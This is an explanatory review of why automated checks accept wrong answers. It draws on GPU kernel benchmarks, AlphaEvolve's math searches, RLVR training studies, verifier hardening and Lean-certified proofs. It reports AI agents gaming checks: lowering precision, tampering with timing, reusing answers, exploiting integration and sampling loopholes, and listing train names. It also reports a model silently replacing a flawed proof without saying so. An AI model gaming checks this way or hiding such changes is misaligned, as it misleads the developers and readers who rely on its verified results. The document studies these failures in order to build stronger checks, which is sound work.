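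The measurements also helped a language model write better tests. Du and colleagues gave it 1,154 faults that had survived the official inputs. When told only that tests might miss subtle bugs, the model wrote inputs that caught 42.9% of the faults. When it was also given the main families of faults and the inputs that were safe to use, it caught 61.0%, although it had more attempts. It caught fewer, 57.3%, when shown the altered lines of code, apparently because it focused on the examples it was shown.

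Testing whole neural networks is harder than testing single operations. Across 48 networks, the official check missed at least 17.3% of detectable faults, and probably more, because Du and colleagues searched less thoroughly for inputs that would expose them. Including faults not yet shown to be detectable, the check missed 43.0%, compared with 25.7% for single operations. The rate was about 90% in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but 11% in ResNet-18, which has branches and repeatedly rescales its signals.

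### Why harsher inputs reject correct kernels

Testing with larger and stranger numbers may catch more faults, but eventually correct kernels fail too. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting first, then adding 1, gives 1. Fast kernels divide long sums among many threads, and two correct kernels may add the same numbers in different orders and get different results.

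For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

n × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. With 4,096 numbers, the limit is about 0.025% of the sum of their sizes. If all the numbers are positive, that is also 0.025% of the answer, well within a 1% tolerance however large the numbers are. But if positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, their sizes might add up to a million while the answer is close to zero. The limit is then about 250, whereas the check allows only 0.01.

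Du and colleagues tested a correct kernel on a calculation that added 4,096 terms. It failed when they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300, but passed on much larger inputs that all had the same sign. They also rebuilt a published testing method that draws numbers from a range spanning six powers of ten. This method caught 86.2% of the faults in their combined set, but rejected correct kernels 107 times. An early version of their own audit had made the same mistake after they guessed another benchmark's settings. They now discard any input on which the known correct kernel fails.

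For two whole-network problems, even the official 32-bit reference program was unreliable. Du and colleagues found that its output differed from a 64-bit run of the same program by more than the benchmark's tolerance in 352 places on one problem and 9,379 on the other. Passing or failing these problems is therefore weak evidence of whether a new kernel is correct.

A better tolerance would account for cancellation. The condition number of a sum is the total of the numbers' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the answer, and it limits how much rounding can be magnified. In *Kernel Contracts*, Veit (2026) recommends deriving tolerances from the number format, the condition number and the accuracy that users need. He argues against copying the measured error of an existing program, because that program's accuracy would then become the pass mark, whatever accuracy the task requires.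 He also wants every check tested on a kernel that is known to be wrong but passes basic tests. If the check cannot tell that kernel from a good one, it is too weak or misstates the requirement. Fault seeding does this with thousands of bad kernels.

*RESOLVE* uses exact tests and proofs instead of a numerical tolerance. An AI agent rewrites the reference and the new kernel as simpler programs, which must reproduce the originals' outputs to the last bit on every test. Agents then try to prove that both programs would compute the same function if numbers had unlimited precision. Of 14 kernels taken through the whole process, 11 passed. Two of the others used operations that the proof system did not support. The last replaced an exponential with a short polynomial, which is a different function but may be accurate enough to use. Without an error tolerance, the method could not determine whether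 it was acceptable. The process took a median of almost two and a half hours per kernel.

### What the optimised systems did

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly tried to find faster solutions to 235 kernel problems. Automatic checks and a language-model judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for cheating. The count excludes undetected cheating and may include false alarms.

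The most common exploit, found in 259 submissions, was lowering the precision. A kernel would calculate with 16-bit numbers and convert the results back to 32 bits. This is faster because 16-bit numbers use half the memory and processors can handle them more quickly. In separate work, Du and colleagues found the same kind of weakness when they seeded faults using a different benchmark, where precision faults were the most likely to escape the check.

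Lin and colleagues allow lower precision for some problems if the results meet tight tolerances. To set tolerances for 16- and 32-bit problems, they ran the reference repeatedly on random inputs and added a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance the reference needed. This is close to the practice that Veit criticises, though stricter than using one loose tolerance for everything. Their evaluator also rejects an all-zeros output when the correct output is not trivial.

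No choice of tolerance would have stopped the other 330 flagged submissions. They generally interfered with the timing or the test program, or avoided doing the work while the clock was running. Some gave correct answers during the accuracy test and reused them during the speed test. This was possible because the submissions were not properly separated from the program testing them. Lin and colleagues responded by running each submission in its own process, changing the inputs between runs and checking that the timing functions were unchanged. Developers of flow simulations rarely need such precautions, because they have no reason to write programs that tamper with the timing.

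A physical limit can help expose tampering. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware could take to do each job. Their chip can move 8 terabytes per second to or from its memory, so a kernel that must move 8 gigabytes needs at least a thousandth of a second. If the measured time is shorter, the timing is wrong, the kernel skipped some work or the limit is wrong. They treat a shorter time only as a reason to investigate, because they calculate the limit from the size of the data, and a kernel could legitimately beat it by, for example, taking advantage of repeated values.

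Some exploits passed both the numerical test and the timing test. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write kernels, and the models sometimes copied the reference program or rewrote only its easy parts. The answers were correct, but the models had not done the intended task, so Baronio and colleagues added a rule that gave no reward to programs that called the standard library's operations.

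Claimed speed-ups have shrunk under stricter checking. According to Du and colleagues, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 1.43 times the speed of the standard library to 0.88 times. The stricter benchmark changed both the inputs and the tolerance, so this fall does not measure how often systems exploited the numerical test.

Fault seeding can separate the effect of hidden inputs from that of a tighter tolerance. Du and colleagues found that *KernelBench-Verified* caught 8.5 percentage points more faults than the original check, with 4.0 points coming from four hidden sets of inputs and 4.5 from a tighter tolerance. The hidden inputs were the original ones multiplied by 1, 3, 0.01 or −1. Their lengths never changed, so they could not expose a kernel that skips the end of a list when the list's length is not a multiple of the kernel's block size.

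### Loopholes in mathematical searches

Numerical scores can be wrong even for problems in pure mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs, scores each program by running it and builds on the best ones. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It also exploited flaws in the scoring, which they called a "cheating phenomenon".

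One such flaw arose when a condition had to hold everywhere but the verifier tested it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at each of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them. The failed physics-informed networks had similarly satisfied their equation at the training points but violated it elsewhere.

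Another problem was to find how strongly a function can overlap with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator estimated the integrals in the score numerically, and such estimates can be far too high for irregular functions. For example, if a function has a spike of height 1 and width 0.001, and the evaluator samples every 0.1 units and hits the spike, it may estimate the spike's area as 0.1 instead of 0.001. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

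The false scores were recognisable because they exceeded 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved to be an upper bound on the true value. A false score of 0.40 would have been harder to spot, because it would have looked like a real improvement on the best example known, which reached 0.37.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed set of intervals. An evaluator can integrate these exactly, apart from rounding, by adding finitely many terms. Like the filter that engineers used against checkerboards, this rule keeps the search away from candidates that the evaluator scores wrongly. Searches over step functions have still improved the best known bounds on four related problems.

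A conservative score avoids the same errors by counting only what the evaluator can guarantee. In the positivity example, no point is more than 0.05 from a tested one. If the function's slope never exceeds 5 in size, its value anywhere is at most 0.25 below its value at the nearest tested point. Such a function must therefore be positive everywhere between the tested points if it is at least 0.5 at each of them. The slope of cos(20πx) reaches about 63, so the same calculation allows a drop of more than 3, and the evaluator would not certify it. This score would also reject some positive functions, but testing more points can reduce these false alarms.

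Exact arithmetic also takes longer. For a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. They call the fast one "leaky", meaning that it can accept false solutions. An evaluator could use the fast verifier during the search and the exact one on the finalists, but if the fast one accepts too many false solutions, every finalist may be false. In their experiments on overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry program and then confirmed the results by dense sampling, so a design that exploited one method would probably have failed the other.

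Rounded arithmetic was enough when a proof justified the tolerance. The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the best known number from 592 to 593. Its score was the total overlap between spheres, which is rarely exactly zero in rounded arithmetic. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a total below about 10⁻²⁰ because they could then prove that a slight adjustment would give an exact arrangement with no overlap.

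## Why does a check that catches honest mistakes fail under selection?

A check with a low false-pass rate can still accept mostly wrong answers if correct ones are rare. Suppose a fraction p of candidates is correct, correct ones always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

Answers that pass a check are less reliable on hard tasks, where fewer candidates are correct, even when nobody is trying to beat the check. If a check passes 1% of wrong answers and half the candidates are correct, an accepted answer is right 99% of the time. If only one in a thousand is correct, then 1,000 candidates contain one correct answer and about ten wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right only 9% of the time. Restoring the 99% would require a check that passes only about 1 in 100,000 wrong answers.

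Retrying until something passes, as with the GPU kernels, makes a false pass more likely when the system can't find the correct answer. If each attempt at such a task has a 1% chance of a false pass, a system that retries up to 500 times will end with one 99% of the time.

### The false-pass rate depends on the producer

The formula treats f as a fixed property of the check, but f also depends on which wrong answers a system gives. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a logical rule that explained the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The ordinary verifier applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given labels. A list of the eastbound trains by name passes, although it is useless for any other train.

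To expose such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and tested the same output again. This tests a metamorphic relation, because a genuine rule works whatever the trains are called. The table gives the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on 250 tasks at each level, and its last two columns are derived from the first two.

| Difficulty | Correct | Wrong answers that passed | Share of wrong answers that passed | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
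|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | 74% | 37 | 57% | 83% |
| Medium | 12% | 147 | 67% | 17% |
| Hard | 3% | 184 | 76% | 4% |

The fall from 83% to 4% comes mostly from the shortage of correct answers. If f had stayed at 57%, the figure would still have fallen to 5%.

The older GPT-4o gave about 680 wrong answers on the same tasks, and none passed the check. By the 3/n rule, its false-pass rate was below about 0.5%. An evaluator who applied that rate to GPT-5 nano would have expected at least 86% of its accepted answers on hard tasks to be correct, but only 4% were.

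Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores a model's answers with an automatic check and makes the accepted ones more likely. None of the models they classed as trained without RLVR used the shortcut. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open Olmo models trained with RLVR didn't use the shortcut either.

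They therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. One was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the version with renamed trains. With the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept climbing while the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero. So the stricter verifier removed that shortcut, but it couldn't reveal one that survives renaming, such as a rule that lists every eastbound train by its full description.

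### How training spreads an accepted error

RLVR gives a correct answer and an accepted error the same reward, so it reinforces whichever the model produces more often. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to a question are correct, 20% are one particular wrong answer that passes the check, and the rest fail. In the simplest case, where training adjusts a separate score for each answer, the share of answers that pass rises from 30% to 75% while the share that are correct rises from 10% to 17%. The wrong answer then starts to replace the correct one, and by the time 98% of answers pass, only 8% are correct. If the correct answer had started at 20% and the accepted error at 10%, the correct answer would have replaced the error instead.

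This example uses a formula from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026). In a real network, answers share parameters, so making one more likely affects the others. Moya and colleagues show that the share of errors among accepted answers then depends on two effects. First, training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their existing share. Second, learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones can also make accepted errors more likely, or it can suppress them strongly enough to reverse their growth.

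Moya and colleagues tested this on a task in which a model replaces a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two. They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepts and 40% wrong answers that it rejects. In that mixture, f, the share of wrong answers that pass, is 43%. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct, so f was above 99%. The hint made the shortcut unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows how far f can rise but not how far it usually does.

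### How much verifier error does training tolerate?

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of verifier error on one task. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, and a program can calculate exactly which of them decided the outcome. The model initially averaged 0.731 out of 1 on policies it had not trained on. The table shows the true score after 150 training steps with different rewards.

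| Reward used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs |
| Based on a policy with one rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs |

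In the first run with the last of these rewards, the flawed score reached 0.940 on the unseen policies while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The reward that checked only the decision failed because almost every answer soon earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

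Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on how often a verifier ranks a worse answer above a better one, and on whether it is too generous or too strict. For the same amount of ranking error, generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, generous verifiers were again worse, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm. The padding reward caused a loss of between 0.02 and 0.10 points in the repeat, compared with about 0.2 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

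*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports the most reassuring result. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a separate set of about a hundred. Zhang then used the separate tests to score both versions on new problems. After 400 steps, the model trained on the weaker, original tests was 0.20 percentage points behind, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Its training reward was 8.37 points higher than the other model's, so a developer who relied on the reward would have overestimated what it had learned.

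False passes did not become more common during training in this experiment. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, both early and late in training. Zhang checked every such program and found that roughly half were wrong, while the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang also ran the experiment on two other models and found no increase in false passes, even after 800 steps, although a modest rise in one of them could have gone unnoticed.

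Part of the disagreement is about what counts as verifier error. Zhang cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which RLVR tolerated random errors of up to 15%. If a verifier reverses its verdict at random 15% of the time, a correct program still receives an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.15, so training favours the correct program. By contrast, a test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. The 15% noise that did so much damage in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment was also far heavier than the figure suggests, because it applied to each of ten features and so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading.

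The errors in Zhang's study were persistent, so random noise doesn't explain the result. A likely reason for it is that the errors differed from problem to problem. Copying the hint worked on every digit task and listing the trains worked on every train task, so a model that learned either trick could use it on all tasks of that kind. But finding a missing test for one Python problem doesn't help a model with the next. On the problem with the largest persistent fault, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different from one another.

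Zhang's runs may also have been too short, or the model too small. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, the gap appeared only halfway through training. They found no shortcuts by the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but found 13 on 1,000 tasks by Olmo 3.1, which had more RLVR training. None of the four studies trained a model larger than 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how much error a leading model's training would tolerate.

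### Does auditing a sample restore correctness?

A developer cannot tell from the training record alone whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Finding the errors requires other knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a rule about trains should still hold when the trains are renamed.

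Audits can supply that knowledge. Moya and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with audits that revealed whether an accepted answer was correct, and they adjusted training to make the audited errors less likely. They designed the adjustment not to slow the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, compared with 2.2% without audits.

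Sampling worked well here partly because the model made the same mistake repeatedly, so correcting it in some answers corrected it in others. If mistakes have little in common, a sample may contain too few examples of each. The audits were also free of error because a program could compute the right digits. Experts auditing superhuman output could miss errors, and training could then reinforce them.

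### Can weaker models repair a check?

Developers can also try to fix a check before a stronger model trains against it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to repair the verifiers for 102 computer tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. They first moved each verifier into a separate workspace that the system under test could not alter. One copy of Luna then looked for ways to pass without doing the task, another proposed repairs, and the process repeated up to 15 times. Each repaired verifier still had to accept known honest solutions, as well as a fresh attempt at the task.

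They then tested the repaired verifiers on stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

| Type of attempt | Before repair | After separation only | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack without seeing the verifier's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with the verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

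Weaker models can therefore make a check considerably harder for a stronger model to beat while only slightly reducing the success rate of honest solutions. Testing the repairs kept that reduction small. Without those tests, attacks with the code visible succeeded slightly less often, at 57.5%, but the success rate of honest solutions fell to 71.2%.

The last row matters most for training, because a model that receives thousands of verdicts can learn about a verifier without reading its code. Further rounds of repair kept lowering the rate, but more slowly, from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds and from 67.0% to 63.1% in the last five. Zeng and colleagues used Sol to judge whether a pass was an attack, so some of its judgments may be wrong. They have not yet tested whether the repaired verifiers reduce false passes when a model trains against them.

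### Checks withheld from training

Developers could keep one check out of training and use it only to measure the result. This worked in three of the experiments above. Renaming the trains revealed the shortcut, the exact score revealed the padding, and the extra Python tests showed how far the training reward exceeded real ability.

A withheld check helps only if it catches errors that the training check accepts. In the digit experiment, 2.2% of the trained model's answers were correct and about 97% were accepted errors. A second check that passed 1% of those errors would raise the chance that an accepted answer was correct to 69%, but one that passed half of them would raise it to only 4%. The developer must measure the share of errors the second check passes on the errors that remain after training, because a second set of tests with the same gaps as the first could catch most ordinary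 bugs but miss all of the remaining errors.

The check must also not influence the developer's choices. Suppose 30% of training runs produce an honest model, 60% produce a shortcut that the withheld check can detect, and 10% produce one that it can't. The check catches six out of every seven bad runs. If the developer discards every run that fails, a quarter of the remaining models still use a shortcut, and running the check on them again provides no new evidence because it can't detect any of those shortcuts. If the developer trains further from these models, the check will still catch new detectable shortcuts, but repeated selection will favour the undetectable ones.

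Repeated scoring gradually reveals a test's answers, even when only the total score is reported. Suppose a withheld test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sheets of random answers. They reverse all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, then take the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 69% on that test, but only 50% on new questions. A developer who keeps whichever changes raise a withheld score uses the same information more slowly, without intending to cheat.

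New questions restore the test's value, and limiting how often developers see the score preserves that value for longer. If each new question takes months of expert work, a developer may run out of withheld questions long before training ends.

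## Which checks hold against a producer that wants to pass?

Some checks stay reliable even when the producer knows exactly how they work. They choose part of the test at random after the producer has committed to an answer. The standard example, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, checks whether a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Freivalds' test avoids this:

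1. Receive C from the producer.
2. Draw a vector r, tossing a coin to make each entry 0 or 1.
3. Compute Br, then multiply A by the result.
4. Compute Cr, and accept C if the two results match.

These steps only ever multiply a matrix by a vector, so one round takes at most 300 million multiplications.

Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The correct product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but suppose the producer returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

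| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes on two of the four vectors, and no wrong answer can pass on more than half of the possible vectors. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row and column. With every other coin toss held fixed, changing the toss for that column from 0 to 1 changes the row's entry in Dr by d, so the entry can't be zero both times. A wrong C therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty rounds reduce the chance to less than one in a million and take under 1% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

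Faster multiplication methods would shrink that saving. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have proved that the work can grow as slowly as n^2.25, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method. Multiplying the matrices in this example would then take less work than 20 rounds of checking, ignoring constant factors, which tend to be large in such methods.

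### Secrecy, retries and rounding

The guarantee depends on the producer not knowing r when it chooses C. If it knows that r will be (1, 1), it can compute A(Br) = (41, 93) and return [[41, 0], [93, 0]], which passes even though the producer never multiplied the matrices. Publishing a longer list of vectors doesn't help much, because some wrong C passes on all of them as long as the list has fewer vectors than the matrix has columns.

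A producer gains little by retrying if the checker uses fresh vectors each time, but a fixed set of tests offers no such protection. A million attempts against 20 rounds of fresh vectors would give the producer about a 60% chance of at least one false pass. Using 60 rounds cuts that chance to less than one in a trillion and only triples the checker's work, a small increase compared with a million attempts.

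Rounding weakens the guarantee, because a checker using ordinary computer arithmetic has to accept small differences between A(Br) and Cr. If it accepts differences of up to τ in each entry, then, ignoring the checker's own rounding, the argument above still works for any entry of C that is wrong by more than 2τ. Changing the coin toss that multiplies that entry shifts the difference by more than 2τ, so the check can't pass for both values of the toss. Smaller errors can pass every time. For example, with τ = 0.01, a 2×2 matrix C in which every entry is wrong by 0.004 passes for every vector r.

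*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) draws the entries of the random vector r from a normal distribution instead of using random 0s and 1s. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product C would then pass with probability zero. In floating-point arithmetic, the probability depends on the number format and the fault, and larger faults are easier to catch. That is reassuring if the faults come from failing hardware, but a producer that wants to pass can choose a small fault, which is harder to catch.

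### Programs that check programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan extended the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker may run the program on other inputs as well as the current one. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the program's answer on the current input is wrong, whatever the program does on other inputs. They also wanted the checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, which forces it to work differently and makes a shared mistake less likely.

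One of their examples concerns two networks, G and H, and whether relabelling the points of one would turn it into the other. Suppose the program being checked answers no. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network matches G. A correct program answers yes whenever the coin picked G and no whenever it picked H. But if G and H do match, the shuffled network looks the same whichever one the coin picked, so the program can only guess, and it passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Recognising the test wouldn't help it, because the question doesn't reveal which answer will pass.

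Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed in 1990 that a checker can sometimes also correct a program's errors. Suppose a program P should return 7x modulo 101, the remainder after dividing 7x by 101, but is wrong on 5% of inputs, including x = 5. To find the answer for 5, the checker picks a random r and computes P(5 + r) − P(r), because running P on 5 repeatedly and taking a vote would never help. With r = 30, correct outputs from P give 43 − 8 = 35, which is 7 × 5. Both 5 + r and r are uniformly random modulo 101, so each difference is right at least 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 such differences is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

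The checker still has to know that P is right on most inputs. The correct function satisfies the metamorphic relation P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y), and a theorem shows that if P violates this relation on 1% of random pairs, it agrees with some function of the form cx on at least 98% of inputs. The relation can't show that c is 7, but a second one, P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7, can. The relations for the sine function accepted sin 3x because no such theorem limited which wrong functions could satisfy them. The method also needs a way to turn any question into random ones whose answers determine the original answer. Nobody knows how to do that for a question about bail or a research plan.

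### Certificates and intervals

A certifying algorithm supplies evidence with its answer, so the checker needs no random questions. For example, a program might report that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which is 21, so none can be larger. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) surveys many such methods. An error in the software library of Mehlhorn's team shows why they are useful. A program wrongly reported that a network couldn't be drawn without crossing lines. A certifying version has to support that answer by pointing to the part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible.

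Interval arithmetic does something similar for real numbers. It replaces each number with a range that must contain it, and rounds the ends outward after every operation. Squaring 1.41 gives 1.9881 and squaring 1.42 gives 2.0164, so the square root of 2 must lie between 1.41 and 1.42. Warwick Tucker used this kind of calculation to prove that the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection, have a chaotic attractor.

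Interval arithmetic can also rule out the loophole AlphaEvolve found when a verifier tested positivity only at separate points. Evaluating cos(20πx) over the whole range from 0 to 0.1 gives −1 to 1, so the verifier would not certify the function as nonnegative. The computed ranges are often wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x evaluates to the range −1 to 1 unless the program accounts for both terms being the same number. The extra width can make the verifier reject a valid result but never causes a false pass.

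All these methods need an exact specification, such as C = AB or "the largest number that divides both". Their limit on how often a wrong answer can pass holds for every producer, including one trained against the check. The condition number gives a similar guarantee for linear equations. Limits measured by seeding faults or sampling past errors apply only to producers whose errors resemble the seeded faults or sampled errors.

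### Kakeya sets in three and four dimensions

The strength of the available check can change from one version of a problem to the next. Georgiev and colleagues found this when they used AlphaEvolve to look for Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. The sets lie in a cubical grid with p points along each side, where p is a prime number and lines that leave one side re-enter on the opposite side. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction. For any one prime, a computer can list the points and confirm that every direction has its line, but the researchers wanted a claim that covers infinitely many primes, which needs a proof.

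In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that builds a set for any suitable prime. A second Google system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the number of points:

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8, for primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points, and for p = 13 it gives 697 of 2,197. The researchers compared such formulas with the sizes of the sets that the programs built, so they would have caught a formula that was off by a single point. Agreement at several primes gave them some confidence in Deep Think's proof. To be certain, they had a third system, AlphaProof, translate one proof into Lean, which checked every step.

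Neither check was available in four dimensions. The size depended on elliptic curves, and Deep Think could give only the leading terms plus an error that grows no faster than a constant times p^1.5. Without the constant, the formula doesn't predict a number for any particular prime, so the researchers had nothing to compare with the computed sizes. The proof was also too hard for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues had to read it themselves. They did the same for a proof in five dimensions.

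Lean could be used only when Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, already contained everything the proof relied on. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the same limitation in a benchmark of open problems, where an 18-page paper could cite a deep result that the Lean version had to derive from first principles.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by a model it had not released. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer counted 14 others that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI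 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the errors, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the one behind the withdrawals.

OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts in Lean, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). That was a smaller share than in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean certificate for every result. Formalising a proof takes extra work, but not necessarily more than finding it. For its separate Navier–Stokes result in September, OpenAI said its model needed about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s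 AI solving problems*.

A Lean certificate can still be misleading. It may contain an extra axiom or the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof, so the checker has to look for both. The proof could also exploit a bug in Lean. According to Root.cz, Anthropic guarded against this in November by running its proof of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, through three separately written checkers. The formal statement may also differ from the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed the match across the release. Even experts make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports errors in 11 of 50 statements that people had formalised and reviewed.

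The best-checked result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. They also note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for the statement to differ from the intended claim.

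A valid certificate doesn't show that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an OpenAI model a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a different, correct proof without flagging the change.

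They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. One lemma uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to bound the first m derivatives of a solution, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. They don't allege that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Readers can rely on the Lean proof to know whether the theorem is true, but they have to check a lemma from the paper separately before reusing it.

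Reading is still the main check on the other 58% of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most to be correct or repairable but some to contain possibly serious errors, Infobae reports. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) examines 38 of the 372 problem families to extract new techniques but does not certify the proofs. By late November, nobody had finished checking the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, and the number theorist Dongryul Kim said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

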